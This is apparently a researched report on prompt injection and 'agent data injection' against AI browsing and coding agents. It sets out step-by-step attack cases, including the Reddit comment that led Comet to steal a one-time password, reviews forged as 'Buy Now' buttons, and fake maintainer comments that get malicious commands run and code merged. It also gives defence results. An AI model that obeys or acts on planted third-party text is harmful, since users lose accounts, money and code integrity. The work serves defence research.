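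The conversion method affects which hidden text reaches the agent. Accessibility trees normally omit blocks that a page doesn't display, but they include alt text because screen readers need it. The extractors passed on Saxton's one-pixel element even though he had marked it as hidden from screen readers. A screenshot would leave out everything on his list except the visible note, along with the part of a long page below the screen. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, every agent could use main-page text that the user had not yet scrolled to.

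OWASP lists alt text and titles among the "safe" attributes of HTML. That is correct for preventing cross-site scripting, because a browser won't run ordinary text in them as code, but a model can still read that text. A shop could therefore follow this advice and still let a reviewer address Alice's agent through a photograph's alt text.

Page metadata is another source of unseen text. It includes the title, a short description for search engines, and Open Graph tags, which other services use to build previews of shared links. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, point out that many assistants fetch these previews automatically, so the text can enter the context without a request from the user. In their experiments, the user asked a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, to summarise a page. The researchers placed secret data in the model's context and instructions in the page's metadata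 and other text. The agent sent the secret to an outside address in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

That rate doesn't apply to Alice's agent, because Lan and colleagues used one small model with a minimal system prompt and gave it raw page text without removing any HTML. But the route exists on ordinary shopping sites. If the shop also puts the seller's product name in the page's metadata, the seller's words will reach the agent through the metadata too.

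### Why role markers don't restore the boundaries

Developers do divide a chat model's input into turns, each marked with a role such as system, user or tool. OpenAI's rule that tool outputs have no authority depends on some such division, because the model must be able to tell a tool's output from the user's request.

A role marker usually covers a whole tool result. When Alice's agent opens the bow-tie page, one marker identifies everything on it as output from the browser tool. If the model respects the marker, it won't follow instructions from any part of the page. But because all the text has the same role, the marker doesn't help the model determine whether "now £15" is the shop's price or a reviewer's remark, or whether the claim that the tie is silk comes from the shop or the seller.

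A browser may not even separate the user's request from the page's text. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Firefox's "Summarize page" button put the page's title and text into the same prompt as the request for a summary, inside tags labelled for the title and the selected text. Marking this prompt as the user's message would also mark anything strangers had written on the page as the user's. Lan and colleagues call this kind of mixing "context flattening".

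A developer could mark each passage separately, but the software must identify where each author's text begins and ends before the conversion discards that information.

### Why script defences don't stop sentences

Villa and Tan call prompt injection through an otherwise benign site *cross-site prompting*, by analogy with cross-site scripting. In both attacks, an attacker uses the site's own features to reach its visitors. But Villa and Tan argue that the defences against scripts don't carry over to prompts.

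A sanitiser can guarantee that a review contains no executable code because code has a definite form, which instructions in ordinary language lack. "Order a size up" is an instruction, but it is also what a shopper wants to learn from a review, and a filter that removed every command would delete it. Villa and Tan conclude that no filter can offer provable security without removing all the content. Their argument doesn't rule out a filter that catches many crude attacks.

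A content security policy doesn't help either, because it controls what a page loads, and the words of a review are already part of the page. A sandboxed frame limits what an advertisement's code can do, but not what an agent does after reading the advertisement.

Sites often limit what strangers' content can do by serving it in a form that browsers treat as passive, such as an image. In 2011, Barth warned browser developers that a new feature giving authority to such content could create vulnerabilities in existing sites. An AI agent that follows instructions in an image or a plain-text comment is such a feature. It could make a shop's page vulnerable even if the developers followed all the rules that applied when they built it.

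### Which browser protections still help

The older protections are still needed. If a reviewer could run a script with the shop's permissions, he could change the prices that Alice's agent reads or press the buttons himself. Villa and Tan assume that the site already prevents this, and their defence depends on it.

Frames also remain useful if the browser filters them before their text reaches the model. While converting the page, the browser still has a record of each frame's origin and can leave out frames from other companies, such as the advertisement. But in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the agents that ignored frames from other origins also ignored frames from the page's own origin, so they excluded more than the same-origin policy requires.

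Agents that read everything on a page can carry information across a boundary that scripts can't cross. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version of their attack, the outer page obtained text from a frame of another origin. In the other, the frame obtained text from the page around it, which an advertisement could use to get Alice's address from the shop's page. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection concerns how easily an attacker could get the agent to cooperate. If the attacker succeeds, the frame's boundary no longer protects the page. Trail of Bits, a security firm that attacked several agentic browsers, also concluded in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that these products don't isolate the agent well enough.

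Software can apply the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing agentic browsers often move data between origins in violation of the policy, even without an attack. They built SOPGuard, which enforces the policy in the open-source browser BrowserOS, and report that it preserves the agent's usefulness and slows it only slightly.

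*SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different way to control what browser agents do with information, includes two test cases where this approach fails. In one, the user wanted to compare a discount on a speaker with its regular price on a shopping search engine. The agent had to carry the product's name from one site to the other, and although this was harmless, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. In the other, a direct message on a social network instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. The address and the profile belong to the same origin, so a rule based on origins doesn't flag the copying. *SPIDES* is a rival design, so its choice of cases isn't neutral, but the problem with the profile follows from the policy's definition.

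Chrome's looser approach, Agent Origin Sets, limits the agent to origins related to the user's task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome selects these origins and whether a malicious page could influence the selection. Even if the selection were perfect, allowing a shop's origin would still give the agent access to the customer reviews on it.

The shop could help customers' browser-based agents by putting each review in its own sandboxed frame, as in WHATWG's example. The browser would then record where each review begins and ends, and that its contents don't have the shop's origin. It still wouldn't record who wrote the review, and an agent that skips all frames couldn't find the best-reviewed tie. If a shop writes reviews directly into its own HTML, the browser has no such boundary to pass on, so software has to infer one from headings and container names, as Prismata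 does.

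## When third-party text is obeyed as an instruction

Even if a shop prevents a review from running as code, a customer's agent can still read the review's text. If the agent obeys that text, someone entitled only to write on the page ends up directing the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an "authority mismatch". In 2025, researchers demonstrated it with a single Reddit comment.

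### A Reddit comment that took over an account

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which was developing a rival agent, found that text on a web page could take control of it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe their demonstration. A comment on a Reddit post contained directions for the agent, covered by a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. The agent then did the following:

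1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read her email address.
2. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed her a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the address and the password in a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then use both to take over the user's Perplexity account. She had done nothing after asking for the summary. This was a staged test, and Chaikin and Sahib report no real victims.

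The attack worked because Comet gave the model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request, and the model treated the comment as part of that request. That mistake alone might have produced only a bad summary. The account was at risk because the same button started an agent that could open other sites logged in as the user. The same-origin policy didn't help, because the agent carried the password from one site to the other, as the user could have done.

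Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers mark page text as untrusted, check each action against the user's request and ask for confirmation before sensitive steps. They also ask why an agent summarising a Reddit discussion needs access to email. Removing that access would have protected the account even if the model had obeyed the page text.

Perplexity released a first fix within two days of the report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then retested Comet and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, doubts that Brave's first recommendation is achievable. He writes that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model distinguish the user's request from the page's content.

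### Attacks limited to what an outsider can write

Some early experiments on how often such attacks work let the attacker control the whole page. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object in *WASP* that such an attacker may not need the agent. For example, someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect every customer's card number directly. For mixed pages, the useful experiments are those in which the attacker can only post content.

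WASP uses working copies of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and a forum like Reddit. The attacker can create issues, posts and comments, but can't change the layout, edit other people's comments or see inside the agent. The attacker has 21 goals, 12 on the code site and nine on the forum, including deleting the user's project, giving the attacker ownership of it and changing the user's email address. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two ordinary tasks on the same site, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. In the planted text, the attacker claimed that the agent had to visit another page and do something there before it could finish the user's task.

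WASP scores each attack twice. The intermediate score counts how often the agent left the user's task to follow the planted text, and the end-to-end score counts how often the attacker's goal was achieved. The tests covered Anthropic's reference agent for computer use, agents running on GPT-4o, and simpler agents running on GPT-4o-mini and o1, two models that OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source. Attackers could divert all of them, but the end-to-end scores were much lower than the intermediate scores because the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence".

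The two scores are easy to confuse. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as finding "attack success rates" between 16% and 86%, but Evtimov and colleagues describe the 86% as partial success. An agent that opens the attacker's page and then gets no further has been hijacked, but the user has not lost her project.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four agents with different levels of access. Do Browser ran inside the user's browser with their logins. Browser Use opened a fresh browser on the user's computer and could read their files. OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator ran on remote machines, though Operator could keep logins the user had given it. The researchers built a travel site called City-Explorer, posted text and images there as an ordinary visitor could, and asked the agents to summarise or analyse the page.

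They avoided open commands to ignore the user. Instead, they wrote text that seemed to help with the task:

| Agent | What the planted text claimed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | Joining a meeting would give a better summary | Joined a video call with the camera and microphone on |
| OpenOperator | More content would appear after a refresh | Reloaded the page for several minutes until it crashed |
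| Operator | The page was out of date | Went to an outside news site |
| Operator | The visible text was only a layout test | Wrote a summary about New York instead |

In other demonstrations, Do Browser sent the user's saved Facebook password to the researchers' server, and Browser Use sent them a file from the user's computer. Shapira and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% across nine types of attack. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attack intended, whether that was giving up a password or making a harmless visit to a news site, so the range is a poor estimate of how often an outsider could cause serious harm. Their threat model also includes advertisements and posts on established sites, but they ran the demonstrations on a site they had built.

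The wording of the user's request also mattered. Operator posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name after she asked it to handle a summary "end-to-end" while she was away. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking first when the request lacked that phrase. The user had meant to delegate the summary, but Operator treated her words as permission for steps that a stranger had added.

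### Detecting planted instructions

A browser can also scan a page for planted instructions before its agent reads it. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, tested how well models do this. They built 14,719 sample pages from the text of real websites and planted attacks in some of them. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to both malicious and clean pages. The threat model includes owners of malicious sites as well as sellers and commenters on honest ones. They then had more than 20 models classify the 3,680 test pages.

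This experiment had no agent that could obey or resist, so its scores are not attack success rates. The table gives one configuration of each model:

| Detector | Malicious pages it caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 (86M) | 22% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, medium) | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 79% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (32K) | 80% | 94% |
| Haiku 4.5 (no thinking) | 87% | 76% |
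| BrowseSafe | 84% | 98% |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe, their own detector, on other pages from the same collection. When they left certain ways of placing an attack out of the training data and then tested the detector on them, its F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. Sonnet 4.5 declined to classify 669 of the 3,680 pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm.

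Detectors generally found instructions in hidden parts of the HTML more easily than instructions worked into visible text. With malicious and clean pages weighted equally, their average accuracy was 84.9% for openly worded attacks and 74.6% for attacks written to look like normal content. This is a problem for mixed pages, because a shop that cleans up its customers' HTML removes most of their hiding places, so a malicious reviewer has to use visible text, where detectors do worse.

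### What researchers find on the live web

Researchers have searched existing web pages for planted instructions to find out how common they are. Three studies published in 2026 differ in whether they identify who planted the text.

| Study | Where it looked | Does it separate owners from visitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and two services that scan internet servers | Yes |
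| Google | Several versions of Common Crawl | No |
| Forcepoint | Live sites flagged by the security company's monitoring | No |

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in Common Crawl, most of them written by site operators. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and visitors can't normally edit. A count of all planted instructions therefore greatly overstates how many come from third parties.

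Attempts to steal data were also rare, with 13 of the 15,387 instructions from all three sources meant to extract private data. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots, and 1,521 to improve or damage a reputation. Most of the rest were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing content. But Common Crawl contains little from pages behind a login, where an agent may have the most access and strangers' messages may be most common.

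For its scan, published in April 2026, Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the surrounding text, and had people check the results. The number of instructions it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the number of additional instructions could be small or large. It says most of what it found appeared to come from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks. But it doesn't count instructions from site owners and visitors separately, so we can't tell from the 32% whether strangers are planting more of them on other people's sites. The archive also leaves out most social media, which Google has reserved for a separate study.

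Forcepoint's report from the same month, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani), describes ten cases, including one that tried to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal and another that tried to make it delete files. Sewani records where each instruction was on the page, such as in an HTML comment or a hidden footer, but not who put it there. Sometimes the content gives a clue about who wrote it. One instruction told AI systems to credit a named person and suggest hiring him for consulting, which the site's owner would have a reason to write. The file-deletion command was visible in a box of page content, and its position alone doesn't show whether a visitor could have posted it.

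Sewani calls these attacks "actively weaponized", but his evidence is the pages' code, which can show that someone attempted an attack but not that an agent obeyed. He also suggests that repeated wording across sites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two April scans. It reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

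Planted instructions are so rare that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl addresses they searched. Zhang and colleagues set BrowseSafe to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean pages. At those rates, the detector would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each planted instruction it caught. The real ratio could be lower, because agents don't visit pages at random, the search missed some attacks, and ordinary pages may be easier to classify than the test pages. Even so, a browser that stopped its agent at every alarm could interrupt users far more often than it protected them.

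### How far older attack rates apply to today's agents

None of these attack rates describes an agent on sale in late 2026. WASP and *Mind the Web* used models such as GPT-4o, and BrowseSafe used 2025 models that only had to detect attacks. The trials by Khodayari and colleagues are more recent but tested only page summaries.

In those trials, closed-source models followed the planted instruction 5 times out of 800 (0.6%), compared with 4.2% for small open-source models. The closed-source models also pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of trials. But in six cases across the whole experiment, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer doesn't prove that it resisted.

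Some of the apparent resistance came from models failing to read the page, which also left them unable to summarise it. When models received the raw server response, with all its code, they obeyed the stranger's comment in only 0.2% of trials, but 25.8% of trials with this input ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long. With plain text, the models obeyed in 3.9% of trials and the error rate was 0.7%.

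Developers have tried to make agents less likely to obey third-party text. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injected instructions in web pages and blocked live connections after some tool calls, while Anthropic combined training with systems that detect and respond to attacks. The problem has persisted in some products. Mozilla confirmed the flaw in its Tabstack service in May 2026, ten months after Brave reported the one in Comet.

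Agents are also getting better at finishing tasks, and this works against the user if a stranger has set the task. The chance that an attack succeeds completely can be written as

P(complete) = P(diverted) × P(finishes | diverted)

In a hypothetical example, an older agent is diverted 50% of the time and then completes the attacker's task 10% of the time, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time. A newer agent is diverted only 10% of the time but then completes the task 90% of the time, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. WASP's low end-to-end scores are therefore weak evidence that more capable agents will be safe.

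A low rate also means less when many agents read the same comment. If each visit carried an independent 0.6% chance of success, an attacker whose comment was read by 500 agents would have a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.95

Real visits aren't independent, because agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The comment might fool nearly all of them or none. But the attacker has to post only one comment, and it stays on the site until someone removes it.

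The attack success rate a developer reports is hard to interpret without the test conditions. An attacker who can change the wording after each failure will succeed more often than one who gets a single attempt, and a test with the browser's confirmation prompts switched on measures the protection from those prompts as well as the model. Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2025 that many of the tests behind developers' published results were private, so outsiders couldn't repeat them on other agents.

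### Whether a trusted site makes an agent more obedient

A trusted site can increase the danger even if its name has no effect on the model. Companies often restrict their agents to a list of approved sites. *IPI-proxy* (2026), which presents a tool for testing web agents, points out that this blocks simple lures but leaves every comment field and third-party widget on an approved site open to attack. The user may also be logged in there, which can give the agent access to a saved card or a private inbox.

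Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites than among less popular ones. Job boards and shopping sites were among the exceptions, with higher rates even near the top of the ranking. These sites often publish text from employers, sellers and customers.

It is harder to establish whether a model is more likely to obey the *same* sentence because it appears on a trusted site. A familiar shop name might make the sentence seem more legitimate, but a model that knows the shop might recognise its review section and treat the sentence as a customer's opinion.

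The experiments described here can't settle this. *Mind the Web* used a single purpose-built site for its demonstrations. WASP used two sites, but with different tasks and attacker goals on each. BrowseSafe varied where the attack appeared, but also rewrote the visible attacks to suit their surroundings, so its comparison mixes the effects of placement and wording.

Khodayari and colleagues gave every model the same 100 instructions in four page formats. The models complied less often in the structured formats, and the researchers attribute this to the markup, which can reveal that an instruction is in a hidden or unusual place. The material around an instruction can therefore affect whether a model follows it. But each instruction stayed with its own page and host, so the test did not measure the effect of a site's reputation.

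A direct test would place the same instruction in the shop's own help text, the seller's listing, a customer review or an advertisement on otherwise identical copies of a page. Each version would be shown with a famous shop's name, an unknown shop's name and no name, giving 12 conditions. The user's task, the agent's tools and the length of the page would stay the same. Researchers would need to shuffle the order of the sections, because a model may pay more attention to text near the top. An intercepting proxy like the one in *IPI-proxy*, which sits between the agent and the web, could insert the instruction as the page loads.

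The test would need many trials because the differences may be small. To distinguish a 4% compliance rate from a 2% rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the researchers would need about 1,140 independent trials per condition. With only 50 trials per condition, they could easily miss a difference of that size.

If agents obeyed the review more often under the famous shop's name, the shop's reputation would be giving strangers' words authority that the shop never granted. If the famous name raised compliance only with the shop's own help text, agents would at least be distinguishing the shop from its customers. Obeying could still be wrong, since under OpenAI's rules the shop's text has no authority over a visiting agent either.

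## When third-party text is taken for the site's own data

Even if Alice's agent ignores every order it finds in a review, it still has to work out which text is a review and which is a button, how many reviews there are, and who wrote each one. A reviewer who can falsify this information can make the agent do the wrong thing as it tries to carry out Alice's request. Choi and colleagues call this attack agent data injection and demonstrated it on eight products, including coding tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

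### Trusted and untrusted parts of one record

The attack exploits the division that Choi and colleagues draw between trusted data, *T*, which a tool or the agent itself generates, and untrusted data, *U*, which outsiders can write. A single record usually has both:

| Record | Trusted part | Untrusted part |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Field names, message number, sender's address | Subject and body |
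| Comment on a code-hosting site | Author's name and role | Text of the comment |
| Element on a web page | Identifier the agent uses to click it | Text written by visitors |
| Tool call | Name of the tool, and the fact that it ran | Outside content it returned |

"Trusted" here means only that an outsider can't normally set the value. In agent data injection, the model assigns an outsider's text to the wrong part of the record. A reviewer who picks "Shop Staff" as his display name hasn't done this, because the shop prints the name he chose and the model reads it correctly. Neither has a job applicant who hides invented experience in a CV, although other researchers have called that "data injection" too. The model correctly attributes the claim to the applicant but wrongly treats it as true.

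Agent data injection makes the model treat the attacker's text in *U* as part of *T*, whereas instruction injection makes the model treat such text as part of the instructions. Because agent data injection leaves the instructions unchanged, the agent keeps working on the user's task, and a defence that looks for departures from that task does not detect the attack.

### Why a model misreads a boundary that a parser respects

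Tools pass data to a model in formats such as JSON, which use punctuation to mark where each field and record begins and ends. When a comment contains the same punctuation, the tool escapes it by adding a mark so that software treats it as ordinary text. A parser (a program that reads the format) follows exact rules, so nothing inside a properly escaped comment can end the comment. This is why attacks on ordinary software, such as cross-site scripting, have to match the syntax exactly.

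A model infers structure from how the text looks, so it can treat part of a comment as the start of a new one when a parser would not. The forged punctuation doesn't have to be correct. Choi and colleagues tried five kinds of incorrect punctuation on GPT-5.2, and each misled it in 35.8% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON data. Whether the forged record was complete mattered more. Across six models, complete records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that didn't form a valid structure. The models seem to respond more to a record's overall structure than to its exact characters.

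*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when a text's style conflicted with its role marker, the representation followed the style more than the marker. The experiments covered roles such as user and tool, so they are only indirect evidence of how models treat author names and buttons.

A web agent's page-reading tool turns a page into a list of entries. The agents that Choi and colleagues examined don't escape visitors' text that looks like an entry, so a reviewer can write a fake entry identical to a real one. Even a strict parser couldn't distinguish the two from the list alone, because the tool discards the review's boundaries before the model sees the text.

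### A review taken for a button

The researchers showed this on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and the open-source Nanobrowser. These agents number the elements on a page and keep a private map from each number to its element. To press a button, the model returns the button's number, and the agent's software looks up the matching element.

In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of the reviews on a shopping page. One review contained text that the model took for a "Read More" button with the same number as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. The model chose "Read More" to get the rest of the reviews, the software matched the number to "Buy Now", and the agent bought the product. The attacker didn't change the shop's buttons or the agent's map, and could predict the number because all three agents numbered elements in order. Antigravity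 also gave the model each element's position on the screen, which the researchers also forged.

Choi and colleagues compare this to cross-site scripting and say it could affect any site with user-generated content. The harm depends on what a single click can do on the site. Their test shop had a one-click purchase button. In a shop with a separate checkout page, the same trick might only add an unwanted tie to Alice's basket.

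### A comment taken for the maintainer's

When Alice tells her agent to apply the maintainer's fix, she gives authority to one person, so the agent has to identify which comments the maintainer wrote. GitHub's own tools return each comment with its author's name and role. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI generally used this information properly and refused to run commands suggested by ordinary users.

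They then posted a single comment that the models read as two, one by the stranger who had written it and one by a maintainer. The fake maintainer comment recommended a command, which the agents mistook for the fix the user had asked for and ran after the user approved it. GitHub had reported the real author correctly throughout.

In practice, the stranger gained the maintainer's authority to instruct the agent, even though Alice's permission never covered him. Her careful wording didn't protect her, because a model trained to ignore strangers' directions will still follow a stranger it takes for the maintainer. When permission is restricted to one person, an attacker also knows whose name to forge.

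The same confusion can lead an agent to report something false, even if it takes no harmful action. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong person as the sender of a message. When connected to the workplace chat service Slack, Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's post to the channel's administrator. The user might then repeat the mistake or act on it.

### A description taken for an earlier check

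A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project's code, with a description written by the contributor that may not match the changes. In the third demonstration, the user asked a coding agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. The agent normally reads the description first and then fetches the code. This time the description caused the model to act as if the agent had already fetched the code and found a harmless change. The agent approved the pull request on that basis and merged the actual change, which was malicious. The attack worked on the same three coding agents.

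Here the attacker forged part of the agent's own history. Choi and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker more scope than forging a name, because he can invent the result of any tool. For instance, he could show a shopping agent a price comparison it never made.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies a related attack, in which someone forges notes in an agent's memory to make it appear that the agent has already completed a safety step. A filter for suspicious wording gave no protection against an attacker who adapted to it, because the successful notes were in ordinary English. The paper's defence checks what actually ran, regardless of how the notes are worded. Similarly, a coding agent's software could block the merging of a pull request unless a separate log, which the contributor can't write to, shows that the agent fetched the code.

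### How often models were misled

Choi and colleagues first tested models without letting them act. Of the 157 test cases, 112 were in JSON and covered things like emails, calendars and code comments, and 45 were formatted as web pages. The models answered questions such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data.

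| Model | Attack success on JSON data | Attack success on web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Most of the JSON data came from real services, but the researchers generated the web pages themselves, in Nanobrowser's format. Every web-page score is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests each model may have faced only about 15 attacks of this kind. If so, a single attack could account for the difference between 93.3% and 100%. The gap between 33.3% and 100% is too large to dismiss, so models seem to differ in how easily a forged button misleads them.

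The second test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 faced 108 new data injection attacks across 96 tasks, and then 935 instruction injection attacks already in the benchmark. With no defence beyond the model's own training, 49.1% of the data injections succeeded (about 53), compared with 0.2% of the instruction injections (about two).

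This comparison exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection is than instruction injection. The researchers wrote the new data injections for the formats in their test, while the instruction injections were of an older kind that OpenAI had trained its model to resist. Instruction injections written for GPT-5.2 might have succeeded more often. But the result shows that a model can resist familiar instruction injections almost perfectly and still accept forged data about half the time.

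### Defences and their cost in completed tasks

Choi and colleagues ran the agent with several existing defences and measured how many attacks got through. They also measured utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | – | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable ending to the name of each field | 28.7% | 83.3% |
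| Progent | Restricts the agent's tool calls according to a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict | Tracks the source of each value and blocks unsafe uses | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL Strict stopped every attack, but the agent completed only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 when it had no added defence. That might be acceptable for an agent that makes bank transfers, but few people would use a shopping assistant that failed at most of its tasks. A less strict version of CaMeL let 23.1% of attacks through. The researchers traced this to a bug that caused some values to lose their labels, so the design might stop more attacks if the bug were fixed.

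Progent's protection depends on its policy. A policy that lets the agent pay only people the user has paid before will block a payment to a forged account number, but one that allows payments to anyone will let it through. Choi and colleagues consider detailed policies effective but laborious to write and maintain for an agent with many tools.

Defences that look for planted instructions did much worse. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text, detected none of the 108 data injections, although it caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections. AlignmentCheck uses a second model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. It did not flag 94 of the 108 data injections, since buying from the wrong account or applying the wrong person's fix still looks like doing what the user asked. It flagged the other 14 for a person to check, but gave the right reason for only one.

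Planning ahead helped only a little. IsolateGPT, which has the agent plan from the user's request before it reads anything else, reduced attack success to 40.7%. A plan to "find the maintainer's fix and apply it" is correct, but the forged comment changes which fix the agent finds. A version of CaMeL that used a separate model to read untrusted text but didn't track sources let through 25.0% of attacks. The separate model couldn't call tools, but it could still pass on a forged value.

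It is safer to let ordinary software decide where a field begins and ends. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a later defence for tool-using agents, does this for the names and addresses an agent may send things to. It stores a channel's name as a single value, so an address that an attacker writes inside the name is never treated as a separate address.

### What random identifiers can protect

The click attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because OpenAI's browser gives each page element a random identifier instead of a sequential number. A reviewer writes his review before the agent opens the page, so he can't know which identifier the "Buy Now" button will get. Choi and colleagues used identifiers of six random characters in their own version of this defense. If each character is a lowercase letter or a digit, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible identifiers.

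In the test without agents, random identifiers reduced the attack success rate on web-page data from 33.3–100% to zero when the attacker didn't know the right identifier. When the researchers gave the attacker the right identifier, the success rate was 60–100%, which for four of the six models was higher than with ordinary numbers. A random identifier therefore works only while it is secret, so the agent should generate new ones each time it reads a page and keep them where the site's scripts can't see them.

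On JSON data, the researchers added the random characters to the end of field names, and attack success fell to 3% or less even when the attacker knew the characters. Secrecy can't explain that result, but the researchers had also told the model to trust only fields with the correct ending, which may have made it more careful.

Random names worked less well in the agent test, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most attacks that had to forge a particular field, such as the sender's address, now failed. The attacks that still succeeded typically added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a list of transactions it had to add up. The agent counted the fake item even though it didn't have the right ending.

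Alice's request for the best-reviewed tie has the same problem. One customer could write a single review that the model reads as 20 enthusiastic ones. A limit of one review per customer won't help if the agent miscounts. Her agent would be safer if it used the average rating that the shop displays, or if ordinary software counted the reviews from the shop's records. Random names also work only in formats with named fields or elements, so they can't protect running text.

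The researchers also tried removing anything from untrusted fields that might look like structure. This reduced attack success to at most 3% on JSON data and 26.7% on web-page data. But links and file paths use many of the same characters, and the models correctly answered only 67% to 81% of ordinary questions, down from 81% to 100%.

### Why asking the user first didn't help

Most of these agents asked for approval before doing anything risky. In Choi and colleagues' test, Claude in Chrome told the user that it wanted to click on the site, but not which button it would press or why. *Agent Data Injection*, an article from the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, describes a later test in which the user approved a plan before the agent had read the page, so the plan couldn't mention a purchase that only the review would cause. The procedure may have differed because the product had changed.

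The coding agents gave more detail, but they based it on the same misreading. Claude Code showed the user the actual command and explained that the maintainer had suggested it. A careful user would find that reassuring, since it was exactly what she had asked for. She could have caught the attack by opening the GitHub thread herself, but that would have meant doing the work she had given the agent.

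A more useful prompt would use records the attacker can't write to. In the click attack, the agent's software had a record that the number belonged to "Buy Now", so it could have shown Alice that label even if the model had misidentified the button. For a command from a comment, the software could show the account name GitHub supplied. Alice would still have to read the prompt each time, and people who approve many harmless steps tend to stop reading.

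The user may not be asked for approval at all. Choi and colleagues describe coding agents that by default ask before running any command. But Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that by late August 2026, Anthropic had made Claude Code's auto mode the default and was relying heavily on it to protect users against prompt injection.

### Retests and the companies' responses

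The models in these experiments date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Choi says in *Agent Data Injection*, a note on his laboratory's website, that the click attack still works on Claude for Chrome with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS dates that retest to July 2026 and says the attack also succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5. With Opus 4.8, the agent recognised the trick and refused to press "OK" on the next screen, but it had already placed the order. The team that discovered the attack also ran the retest, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it doesn't include a success rate.

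Low injection rates for later models don't show that this problem is solved either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 5 with two extra layers of protection, and 3.7% of the time without them. One layer scans incoming data for hidden instructions, which a forged author's name doesn't contain. The other blocks dangerous actions, so it might stop some data injections if it recognises an ordinary-looking purchase or merge as dangerous.

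An attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data, and all the tests assumed that he did. If the software runs on the user's computer, he can often find out by inspecting his own copy. Formats used only on a company's servers are harder to discover. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had persuaded GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal their formats, with varying effort (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026). The July 2026 article found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

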